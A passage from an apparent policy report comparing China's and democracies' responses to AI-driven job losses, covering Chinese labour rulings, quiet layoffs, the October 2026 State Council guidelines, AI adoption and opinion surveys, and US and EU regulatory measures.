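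Central control affects how such rulings spread. The Beijing labour bureau published its case as one of the year's ten "typical" cases. The Hangzhou court released its ruling just before May Day, in a set of examples about protecting both AI companies and their workers, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). Scanlon compares these model cases to precedent in American law because they guide other tribunals in similar disputes. China changed what its labour law means in practice within months, without passing a new law.

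The rulings mainly compensate workers at the employer's expense. Normal severance is usually a month's pay for each year of service, and an employer who dismisses someone unlawfully owes twice that. For a woman who has worked for ten years and earns 10,000 yuan a month, lawful dismissal costs the company 110,000 yuan, including an extra month's pay in place of notice, while unlawful dismissal costs 200,000. If AI can do her job for 3,000 yuan a month, the company saves 7,000 a month and recovers the extra 90,000 in about 13 months, so the penalty delays her replacement but does not prevent it.

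The delay is shorter if most workers never bring a case. Stephen G. found Chinese internet users arguing that employers risk little, because arbitration is tedious and workers fear that a record of it will deter future employers. If only one dismissed worker in five claimed and won, the company's expected extra cost would fall from 90,000 yuan to 18,000 yuan, and it would recover that amount in less than three months.

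Two experts in Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) disagree about how much protection Chinese workers have. Guang Li, an employment lawyer at Taylor Wessing in Munich, says that Chinese law is in some respects more protective than Germany's. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, says that the state lacks the capacity, and "frankly, the interest", to enforce its own laws rigorously. If both are right, China has enough authority to make protective rules, and its problem is enforcing them.

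### Quiet layoffs

Companies soon cut jobs in ways the rulings did not cover. For *China Inc Deploys 'Quiet' Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026), Reuters interviewed nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising who described small rounds of cuts intended to avoid official attention. Liu, a 26-year-old contractor in Hangzhou, worked for a large internet company that ordered its staff to use AI tools, including an agent called OpenClaw. Once people have written their routines into OpenClaw, she said, "they can basically be fired". In March the company began quietly dismissing contractors, and it also hired fewer graduates.

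According to Reuters, companies need government approval to cut more than 10 per cent of their workforce, so they have a reason to stay below that level. An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division expected gradual cuts and unfilled vacancies instead of one large round of layoffs. A senior manager at a financial technology company said that private firms would have to tolerate "some level of inefficiency" to avoid mass layoffs with political consequences. That inefficiency is a cost of maintaining stability that the government does not pay directly or record in a budget.

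A company can shrink a long way without dismissing anyone. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, a tenth of its staff leave each year, and it hires nobody to replace them. After four years it has 656 employees, and it has removed more than a third of its jobs without breaking a contract or asking for approval. This harms the 344 people who would have taken those jobs, and they cannot sue the company because it never employed them.

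Many of those people are young. In mid-2023, youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent and the national statistics bureau stopped publishing the figure for several months. It resumed with a new method that excludes students. By that measure, the rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 18.9 per cent in August 2025, fell to 16.9 per cent by March 2026, and was still nearly one in six in June. The overall urban rate is about 5 per cent. Nobody can say how much of this is due to AI, because the property slump and weak private hiring would keep young people out of work anyway. A record 12.7 million students were also graduating in 2026.

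Some companies cut jobs openly. *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (Chan and Fu, Associated Press, 2026) describes Fei Zhaojun, a 40-year-old programmer in Beijing. His boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human programmers, and two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. A translator in Chengdu said that pay in his trade had fallen by more than half. He now gets extra work training an AI model to translate. Labour law does not help him because he was not dismissed.

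Quiet layoffs also make the harm harder for the government to see. A company that lets contracts expire has no reason to tell officials that AI was the cause, and it has a strong reason to stay silent if they respond to such reports by blocking further cuts. Social insurance records would show a company's falling headcount, but not the graduates it never hired. The rules that suppress visible layoffs may therefore make the government's early warnings less reliable.

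### The guidelines of October 2026

In January 2026, the labour ministry promised a policy on AI and jobs. The General Office of the State Council (2026), a higher authority, issued it on 23 October as guidelines for every province and ministry, with 18 tasks in six areas.

Most of the tasks promote AI or prepare people to work with it. Provinces are to continue AI Plus, universities are to open new AI courses at exceptional speed, and local governments are to train graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed. The main restraints are in the sixth and seventh tasks. Under these, officials should introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. In labour-intensive industries, they should be prudent about the scope, intensity and pace of its use, and minimise the impact on workers. The General Office also encourages companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period",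 in which they warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale and help them move to other jobs.

Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, notes that no equally authoritative Chinese body had previously called so clearly for slower adoption. But the guidelines specify neither the length of the buffer period nor a penalty for companies that ignore it. They also omit the figures from two earlier, firmer proposals. At the 2025 session of parliament, Liu Qingfeng, the head of the AI company iFlytek, suggested a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs and a special insurance scheme for jobs lost to AI. Lü Guoquan of the official trade union federation pointed to foreign practices that China might copy, such as stopping a company from replacing more than 30 per cent of the workers in any one position.

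The job-risk assessments are more concrete. If a company needs government permission to enter a market and its AI project might cause large job losses, officials are now supposed to assess that risk in the same review. A driverless taxi company would probably fall under this rule. An advertising agency that replaces its copywriters with a chatbot needs no such permission, so officials would assess its plans only if they chose to. The guidelines require the relevant departments to arrange help for workers who will have to change jobs, but they do not require officials to refuse permission after a bad assessment.

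The measures do different things to the cost:

| Measure | How binding it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Prudent pace in labour-intensive industries | An instruction to officials, without numbers | Reduces harm by slowing adoption |
| Job-risk assessment | Expected for high-impact projects that need market-access approval, discretionary for others | Reduces harm if officials act on the result |
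| Advance notice and buffer period | Companies are encouraged to try it | Reduces harm by giving workers time, and compensates them if wages continue |
| Retraining and job placement | A task for local governments, without a budget | Reduces harm if suitable jobs exist |
| Unemployment insurance | An existing right for insured workers | Compensates |
| Joint handling of "labour-relations risks" | A task for officials, without a stated method | Could settle disputes or suppress them |

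Under the last measure, a city might respond to a dispute by making a company pay its dismissed workers, arresting the people who organised them, or doing both, as Liaoyang did during the state-firm layoffs. The General Office also tells officials to improve publicity and create a good "social atmosphere" for employment.

Some of this work on public mood was already under way. Sheehan describes a Science and Technology Daily article that argued anxiety about technology had to be "controllable" and told online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who don't use AI will be left behind. Calming exaggerated fear can be useful, but it becomes suppression when it stops people from learning that others in their trade are losing work too. So far the public record contains much more evidence of persuasion than of force over AI and jobs, though China's ordinary controls on protest and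 independent unions still apply, whether or not an AI policy mentions them.

### The missing money

The guidelines contain no budget for displaced workers. *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) describes the guidelines as an attempt to move from responding to layoffs towards preventing them. Successful prevention would reduce the need for compensation. The funds the General Office names invest in companies or pay for research. It also offers special loans to AI companies that create jobs, so the help for workers depends on what those companies do.

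The promise of full and timely unemployment benefits covers only people who have paid into the insurance scheme, and many of China's 200 million gig workers have not. For them, the guidelines encourage joining the pension scheme and expanding trials of work-injury insurance, neither of which replaces lost wages.

China has compensated workers and limited the harm from planned job losses before. Stephen G. reports that between 2016 and 2020 the central government committed 100 billion yuan to support an estimated 1.3 million coal workers as it closed mines, and expected local governments to contribute similar amounts. In the mining city of Wuhai, the money paid for early retirement, severance and overdue wages. The city also attracted chemical plants, which by 2020 employed more people than its mines, and there were no reports of anyone there petitioning the government.

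The same fund also covered roughly 500,000 steelworkers, so central funding averaged about 55,000 yuan per worker. According to Reuters, Citibank estimates that 9.6 per cent of Chinese jobs, roughly 70 million, are at high risk from AI. If a tenth of those jobs disappeared, paying 7 million people at the same rate would cost about 390 billion yuan, less than a third of China's estimated spending on stability maintenance in 2019. If all 70 million disappeared, it would cost 3.9 trillion yuan.

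The central government could probably afford the smaller sum, but local governments, which pay for most public services, would struggle. Many are heavily in debt, and Stephen G. quotes a saying among local civil servants that they can count on three months' wages a year and hope for six. Wuhai also had a growing industry to attract, but if AI is replacing office workers everywhere, it is hard to say which industry a city should try to attract.

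The leadership's unwillingness to expand welfare is also part of the problem. Xi Jinping wrote in 2022 that China must avoid "the idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", and he has criticised Latin American countries for creating "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes". Sheehan thinks this reflects real conviction as well as concern about cost. Central control gives Xi's view unusual weight, but it could also allow a rapid reversal if he changed his mind, as it did at the end of zero-Covid.

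### What Chinese economists fear

The Chinese economists Farquharson surveyed disagree about AI's long-run effect on jobs, but nearly all expect severe disruption in the near term. Chinese companies already face weak demand, so they use AI to cut costs. Many of the economists fear a downward spiral in which displaced workers spend less, prices and profits fall, and companies have more reason to cut costs. *The AI Layoff Trap* models the same problem formally, but in China the spiral would hit an economy where households are already reluctant to spend. Exports could replace some of the lost sales, but not those at the shops and restaurants that laid-off workers stop visiting.

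Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is the best-known participant in this debate. In *Guiding AI to Create More and Better Jobs* (2025), he warned that AI might create fewer jobs than it destroys, and that the new jobs might arrive later. He wants the government to steer developers towards AI that helps workers instead of replacing them. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, he calls for changes to the welfare system and to household registration, which ties many public services to where a person is officially registered. A migrant who loses a job in Shenzhen may have a weaker claim to these services there than a neighbour born in the city.

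By February 2026 Cai had gone further, arguing that AI would increasingly replace human work of all kinds and that Beijing should consider a universal basic income and subsidies for work that people value for its human character, such as the performing arts. A prominent establishment economist can propose this in public even though the leader has condemned welfarism. Expert criticism still reaches the government, but workers can't organise to support it.

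Bai, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *The Self-Learning Ability of AI, Employment Shocks and Statutory Working Hours*, start with a standard model of automation in which machines take over old tasks while people find work in new ones. They add AI's ability to teach itself, which could let it learn the new tasks too, and the predicted effect on employment becomes worse. They propose gradually shortening the legal working week. If ten people each work 40 hours, cutting the week to 36 hours would require about 11 people to do the same work. But if the ten kept their full pay, each hour of their work would cost more, and their employer would have a stronger reason to automate it. The shorter week would also need to be enforced, and many people already work longer than the law allows.

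Each way of paying for a larger safety net has a drawback. Some economists propose "skills accounts" for retraining, funded by workers, employers and the state, but workers with falling wages would have little to contribute. Others discuss a tax on robots or on monopoly profits from AI, but worry that it would discourage companies from modernising. One economist in Farquharson's survey thinks that social security reform could take 10 to 20 years, and by then falling prices might be entrenched. Reform could be this slow even without elections, because the government would have to find the money, agree on how to divide the cost between Beijing and the provinces, and build the administration, and an order from the top can't do all of this quickly.

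A simpler problem with retraining is that the new jobs may be poor. State media have promoted work such as labelling data for AI models and making AI videos. On social media, people who tried these jobs describe low pay, repetitive tasks and certificates that employers don't value. The work can also be unstable, as it has been in short online dramas. The number of series with human actors fell by about 75 per cent in a year as AI-made series replaced them, and one producer told Reuters that her studio's production department had shrunk from between 30 and 40 people to groups of about ten. There was soon a glut of AI-made series, viewers complained, and the government began to support human actors again.

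### Costs other than jobs

China has more experience of controlling what algorithms show and what AI produces. In September 2020 a Chinese magazine described how delivery platforms set such tight time limits that drivers had to break traffic rules to meet them. The article angered the public, and state media joined in the criticism. The next year the government told platforms to relax the limits and to pay at least the minimum wage, and it drew up the algorithm-filing rules that have applied since 2022. The government's response reduced the danger to drivers and pedestrians, but it depended on a journalist being free enough to report the problem.

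The filing system became the model for later rules on synthetic media and generative AI. Some of these rules protect people from fraud, such as by labelling AI-generated videos, and others protect the Party from criticism by controlling political content. After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, leaders worried more about catching up with America. Sheehan reports that the internet regulator greatly weakened its planned rules on generative AI and became more helpful to companies. In that case, China chose speed over control without pressure from voters or courts.

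The regulator also tries to limit how officials use AI. The *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application* of AI models in government, translated by CSET, encourage offices to use AI for paperwork, surveillance and forecasting, but urge lower levels of government to use the same systems as their superiors. Sharing systems prevents a county from buying an unsuitable model on impulse, but a fault in one system could affect many counties at once.

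Openly released models are harder to control. In AI Plus, the State Council encourages open-source AI, and the October guidelines promise new open-source communities and projects. Free models help small companies adopt AI cheaply, which serves the goal of rapid adoption. But once a developer releases a model, anyone can copy it, change it and run it on a private computer. The government can require a public chatbot to register, but it has no comparable way to count the private copies that replace bookkeepers, or to withdraw them all after a serious fault. OpenClaw, which is free to download, spread through Chinese offices within weeks, and there was no large project for officials to assess beforehand.

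The policy on open models therefore makes the pace of deployment harder to control. Officials can slow a fleet of driverless taxis by withholding permits, but they can't easily slow thousands of small firms that download the same software. To regain that control, the government would have to restrict open models and lose some of the rapid adoption they make possible.

### A special capacity or a loss of speed?

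Supporters of the authoritarian-advantage argument could cite the October guidelines as evidence. Within 14 months of launching AI Plus, and before unemployment from AI had become a national crisis, the government noticed a danger, used model cases to change how employers could dismiss workers, and gave every province the same instructions. By contrast, America took more than a decade to respond to Chinese imports.

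Scanlon draws the opposite lesson, that the Party may be less able to adopt disruptive AI than outsiders assume. She argues that its claim to rule depends on rising living standards, and that its fear of collective action makes it sensitive to complaints. The freeze on driverless taxis supports her argument. An industry representative also told her in November 2025 that the delivery platform Meituan had limited its driverless vehicles under government pressure to protect its couriers, though this is one person's account.

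The two views are compatible up to a point, since being able to slow an industry by order is a kind of state capacity. But the argument for an authoritarian advantage holds only if the government can contain the damage without losing speed. If it contains the damage mainly by slowing down, the gains it gives up may cancel out the benefit.

The available data do not show a general slowdown. The market research company IDC found that the share of Chinese industrial companies reporting use of AI models and agents rose from 9.6 per cent in 2024 to 47.5 per cent in 2025. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) gives a lower official figure, with more than 30 per cent of manufacturers above a minimum size using AI by the end of 2025. Both figures predate the October guidelines, and a company may report using AI long before AI changes many of its jobs. At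 one technology company, a manager ranks engineers by how much AI computing they use, which raises recorded use whether or not AI improves their work.

Officials have been selective in restraining automation. They have slowed the machines that threaten taxi drivers and couriers, who work in public, know each other and can stop a city's traffic. But they have done little to stop companies from cutting opportunities for new graduates. Those who fail to find a first job are scattered and have no shared employer to protest against. This fits the theory that rulers protect people who could cause trouble more readily than people who suffer quietly. The government has therefore so far controlled visible layoffs better than the loss of work.

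Very little in the guidelines requires an autocracy. Since 1989, American law has required most large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, while China's guidelines only encourage companies to warn workers before introducing AI on a large scale. Democracies can also fund retraining and make unfair dismissal expensive. China is more distinctive in being able to slow a profitable project for the sake of jobs without having to defend the decision in court or parliament. Sheehan suspects that the authorities see such restraints as a way to gain time, and he doubts the restraints would last if competition put companies, or the whole economy, under greater pressure.

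The value of that time depends on how the government uses it. A two-year delay would help a 45-year-old accountant if she spent it on paid training for a job that existed at the end. If she spent it in a post her employer was waiting to abolish, she would be two years older when she lost it, and her employer would have gone without the savings.

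## Adoption, public opinion and policy: comparing democracies and autocracies now

Even if China can contain the damage from AI, authoritarian states have an advantage only if democracies do worse. Angry voters, lawsuits and divided governments would have to hold back useful AI, or leave nobody able to act when it does harm. If that were already happening, people and firms in democracies should be using AI less than those in similar autocracies, and least where the public is most worried.

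### Use by people

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), one of the widest comparisons, estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. The estimate starts from anonymised activity on more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft then adjusts for other devices, internet access and population.

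In the second quarter of 2026, generative AI use reached 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 64.3 per cent in Singapore and 18.8 per cent worldwide, the Thai news site RYT9 reported in *Microsoft Reveals Continued Growth in Generative AI Use Worldwide* (2026). The United States ranked 21st at 33 per cent, and Norway, Ireland and France were all close to 50 per cent, according to the Chinese site Ifeng's *Microsoft Report* (2026). Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) covers more countries, including China at 16.3 per cent and Russia at 8 per cent. The table gives examples from it for the second half of 2025.

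| | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| High-income countries | UAE 64.0%, Qatar 38.3%, Saudi Arabia 26.2%, Kuwait 19.1% | Norway 46.4%, France 44.0%, Germany 28.6%, United States 28.3%, Japan 19.1% |
| Middle-income countries | Jordan 27.0%, Vietnam 23.5%, China 16.3%, Kazakhstan 13.7%, Cambodia 5.1% | Colombia 22.0%, South Africa 21.1%, Mexico 17.8%, Brazil 17.1%, India 15.7% |

Singapore is hard to classify because it holds regular elections, but one party has governed since 1959 under rules that favour it. Even if it counts as an autocracy, 17 of the top 20 countries were still democracies. That partly reflects income, because most rich countries are democracies. Among countries with similar incomes, political system explains little. Kuwait and Japan had the same rate, and China's was close to Brazil's.

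The UAE is the best example of an autocracy that spreads AI quickly. Microsoft credits its early start (it appointed a minister for AI in 2017), its visas for skilled workers and its rules that let companies experiment. A democracy could copy all of these, but it could not easily copy the UAE's population, since about nine in ten residents are foreigners, most of whom need a job or a sponsor to stay. If AI replaces a clerk from Manila who works in Dubai, she usually has to find another job within months or leave. If she leaves, the cost of her unemployment falls on the Philippines, whereas China can't send its unemployed abroad.

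Language matters more than regime type in some countries. South Korea's AI adoption rate rose from 25.9 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 40.6 per cent a year later, the fastest rise of any large economy Microsoft describes. OpenAI's models had become much better at Korean. GPT-3.5 scored 16 on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. The government also promoted AI, and a fashion for cartoon-style AI pictures drew in new users. Adoption rose despite political turmoil in the preceding months, when the president declared martial law and the constitutional court removed him from office.

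Access to chips explains little about personal use, because someone in Oslo can use a model that runs in another country. The United States has the most advanced models and the most computing power, yet it ranks below 20 other countries in personal use. Access to models matters more. American companies don't offer their leading chatbots in China or Russia, and China blocks many foreign services. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free, had 89 per cent of the market in China and 43 per cent in Russia.

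### Why China's rank is uncertain

Microsoft may greatly underestimate use in China, where many people use AI through phone apps that Windows computers do not record. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the figures for Russia, Iran and parts of China are less certain than others. Microsoft put Chinese use at 15.4 per cent for the first half of 2025, while the China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys internet users, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population.

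A survey not run by China's government also suggests a higher figure. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 37 countries between April and July 2026. In China, 35 per cent of respondents said they used AI every day, compared with 46 per cent in Singapore and 29 per cent in Canada, according to the French site Begeek's *AI: In the United States, Even Daily Users Remain Worried* (2026). China ranks above Canada in Gallup's survey but far below it in Microsoft's estimates.

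In democracies, too, people report more use than Microsoft detects. In a 21-country survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) found that more than half of respondents in 20 countries had used an AI application in the past year. China's official figure of 36.5 per cent therefore can't be compared directly with Microsoft's 26.3 per cent for the United States in the same half-year. Present data are not good enough to say with confidence which country has the larger share of users.

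### Use by firms

Business use matters more for the argument, because firms decide whether to replace workers. The available figures are even less comparable:

| Place | Firms counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| United States, late 2026 | Businesses of all sizes | About 25% |
| European Union, 2025 | Ten or more workers | 20% |
| Denmark, 2025 | Ten or more workers | 42% |
| Singapore, 2024 | Small and medium-sized firms | 14.5% |
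| Singapore, 2024 | Larger firms | 62.5% |
| China, end of 2025 | Manufacturers above a minimum size | More than 30% |

The American figure comes from the Census Bureau, as Fortune reported in "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). The bureau's survey includes many tiny businesses, which tend to use less AI. The European figures come from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, and the Singaporean ones from the government's technology agency. The Chinese figure is the official one, which is well below IDC's estimate.

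The gap between Singapore's large and small firms shows that a survey's result depends heavily on which firms it includes. If half of a country's 100 largest firms and a tenth of its other 900 used AI, a survey of large firms would report 50 per cent and a survey of all firms 14 per cent. The omission of small firms could account for China's entire lead over the United States in the table.

Denmark, Frey's example of a democracy with generous unemployment benefits, had the highest adoption rate in the EU, more than twice the average. Danish firms were already highly digital, so this one case can't show that generous benefits speed up adoption, but they have not prevented it. Romania, another EU democracy, had a rate of only about 5 per cent.

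None of these figures measures how deeply firms use AI. A company where one employee drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department.

### Worried countries that use AI anyway

Americans are unusually hostile to AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, "Most adults think AI is developing too fast", 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. Our World in Data compared five surveys with different questions in "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026) and found more negative than positive answers in each. In one of these, a Quinnipiac poll from September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

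People elsewhere are more divided. For *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), Ipsos asked people in 32 countries whether products and services using AI made them nervous, and whether they made them excited. Nearly equal numbers agreed with each statement, and many agreed with both. Ipsos's *The British reserve* reports that 62 per cent of people in Britain were nervous and 29 per cent were excited. People in Asia and Latin America were more positive. This pattern does not follow regime type, since most Latin American countries are democracies. Ipsos interviews people online, so in poorer countries its respondents tend to be richer and better educated than the general population.

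The wording of a survey question can change the result considerably. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Concern was more common than excitement everywhere except Israel and South Korea (Economics Observatory, *Who trusts AI*). But when Gallup asked in 2026 about a range of feelings, including curiosity, positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Someone who is curious about AI but fears for her job could give Gallup a positive answer and Pew a negative one.

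A separate Pew survey of 37 countries found pessimism about AI's effects on both jobs and inequality (Lippert, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, 2026). People in high-income countries were more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income ones (Southern, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*, 2026). Office work, which AI threatens first, is more common in rich countries.

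Public worry does not seem to paralyse democracies, as the most worried ones tend to use AI more, not less. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026), a Gallup scientist names the Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand and Ireland among the most worried countries. In early 2026, Microsoft put AI use in these five at 37 to 48 per cent, more than twice the world average and above the US rate. In America, 68 per cent of daily users told Gallup that they were worried.

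This evidence covers only personal use, and a woman who asks a chatbot for recipes may still vote against a data centre near her home. Usage rates in these countries might also have been even higher if people had worried less. Frequent users in the survey tended to trust AI more and worry less, but Gallup can't tell whether using AI made them comfortable with it or they used it because they were already comfortable.

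### Reading answers given under censorship

Gallup found that 90 per cent of respondents in China felt positive about AI, the highest figure that Begeek reports. The government has made AI a national programme, so respondents may worry that criticising AI will sound like criticising the Party. A supporter of the authoritarian-advantage argument could therefore be wrong to take the figure as a sign that China will face little resistance.

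A list experiment can show how many people hide their views. Chen and Yang's study used this method to let students express distrust without identifying themselves. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy sport", and reports only how many are true. The second group sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the government". If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, about 60 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement. If 90 per cent agree when asked directly, about 30 percentage points of that support may be false.

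The method protects respondents but makes the estimates less precise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 8 points, compared with 2 points for a direct question. A respondent who agrees with all four statements still reveals her answer, so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people would accept all of them or reject all of them. Some people may still not trust the protection.

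Two studies have found that direct survey questions greatly overstate support for the regime in China. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) ran four list experiments online and estimated the overstatement at about 25 percentage points. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found that more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. But Chen and Yang's Beijing students gave almost the same answers either way, so the distortion depends on who is answering and what researchers ask.

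These experiments were about politics, and people probably feel freer to criticise a chatbot than the Party. Even if the distortion were as large for AI, positive feelings in China would fall from 90 to about 65 per cent, still a clear majority. Fear is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Gallup found similar enthusiasm (87 per cent) in Kenya, where people can criticise AI more freely. In Egypt, an autocracy, negative feelings outweighed positive ones. Gallup had planned to check whether its definition of AI would produce comparable answers in different countries.

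List experiments can't correct for what censorship does to people's knowledge. If a clerk in Chengdu has never read about AI layoffs in other cities, she may be sincerely optimistic and would say so in any kind of survey. Her opinion could change quickly once her friends start losing their jobs. A government that relies on high approval of AI could therefore overestimate how much disruption people will accept.

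### Central levers in the United States and Europe

Democratic governments can also act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order that month called for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The president and his officials did all this without a vote in Congress, so in its dealings with a few large companies the American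 government had almost as few veto players as China's.

It also had some of the same weaknesses. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge whether withdrawing the models for 19 days prevented serious harm or just deprived users of them. Control over a few laboratories also gives Washington little influence over how thousands of ordinary firms use AI, and none over copies of open models that people have already downloaded.

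Public distrust makes this secrecy riskier. Only 31 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, the lowest share in any country surveyed, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The average was 54 per cent, and the share in Singapore was 81 per cent. Yet Americans are more likely to fear too little regulation than too much, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026).

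The European Union chose detailed legislation, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed that August. Rules for "high-risk" uses, which include AI that helps decide whom to hire or dismiss, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of these rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on those dates in May 2026.

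Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready. The postponement gives them more time but also delays protection for workers. Europe, often cited as a democracy that regulates too much, gave way to pressure for speed here, much as China did when it weakened its draft rules on generative AI.

### Help for displaced workers

Democracies are weaker where a problem needs money and new legislation. The United States has no national programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks, and these usually replace less than half a worker's wages. The programme for people displaced by imports stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022 because Congress did not renew it.

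The American government also has trouble finding out how many people AI displaces. In 2025 New York State added a question to its mass-layoff form asking whether automation had contributed, but companies have rarely answered yes. Two senators, Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, introduced a bill in November 2025 that would make large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. American employers have less to fear from officials than Chinese employers do, but they also have reasons to stay silent, such as avoiding bad publicity. A free press can investigate them, but it can't detect when a firm decides not to advertise a vacancy.

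European governments already pay more generous benefits. In Denmark, insured workers who lose their jobs can receive up to 90 per cent of their previous wages for up to two years. The payments are capped, so a programmer still loses a much larger share of her income than a cashier does. The EU also has a fund that pays for retraining after large layoffs, including those caused by automation. It usually requires at least 200 people to lose their jobs, so layoffs of a few people at a time would not qualify.

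Neither democracies nor autocracies have yet set up compensation for mass unemployment from AI. China's October guidelines include no budget for it, the United States has no programme, and Europe would rely on benefits designed for ordinary unemployment. Of the three, Europe has the best administrative system for paying people, while China can more easily tell firms to wait.

### Delay or early warning

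Local opposition does slow some projects in democracies. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to American data centres, counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed in about three months of 2025. If those data centres would have run useful medical or industrial systems, patients and firms lost something. But residents who complained about water use and electricity bills may also have exposed costs that the developers of the same projects would otherwise have passed on to them.

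Driverless taxis offer a clearer case. In October 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about six metres. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits. The state accused the company of initially failing to disclose the dragging, and Cruise later admitted giving federal investigators a false report. Its rival Waymo kept operating and expanded to more cities. After the mass failure in Wuhan, Chinese regulators suspended new licences nationwide. California's regulators removed only the company with the known fault and so lost less of the technology's benefit, but two incidents can't establish a general difference between democracies and autocracies.

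A delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits lost. Suppose an AI system in a hospital would bring benefits of 100 a year, and public objections delay it by a year. If the objections lead engineers to fix a fault that would have done 40 in harm a year for five years, the country loses 100 in benefits but avoids 200 in harm. If the fault would have done only 10 in harm a year, the delay prevents 50 in harm and the country is worse off. If the hospital installs the same system a year late without fixing anything, the country loses 100 in benefits and prevents no harm.

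Researchers could therefore follow delayed projects and check whether the developers changed them in ways that reduced harm. They could also compare places within one country. *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes Microsoft's estimates of AI use by state and county. If counties with strong opposition later had fewer accidents than other counties but similar AI use, that would support the view that opposition serves as an early warning. Lower use with the same rate of accidents would support the view that opposition mainly delays useful technology.

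Comparing countries would be harder, because an autocracy may record fewer AI accidents simply because people are afraid to report them. Researchers could start with faults in software that both kinds of country use, then measure how long each took to correct them. To measure the harm itself, they would need records that officials can't easily alter, just as excess mortality revealed Covid deaths missing from official counts. Claims made to foreign insurers for factory accidents might be one such record.
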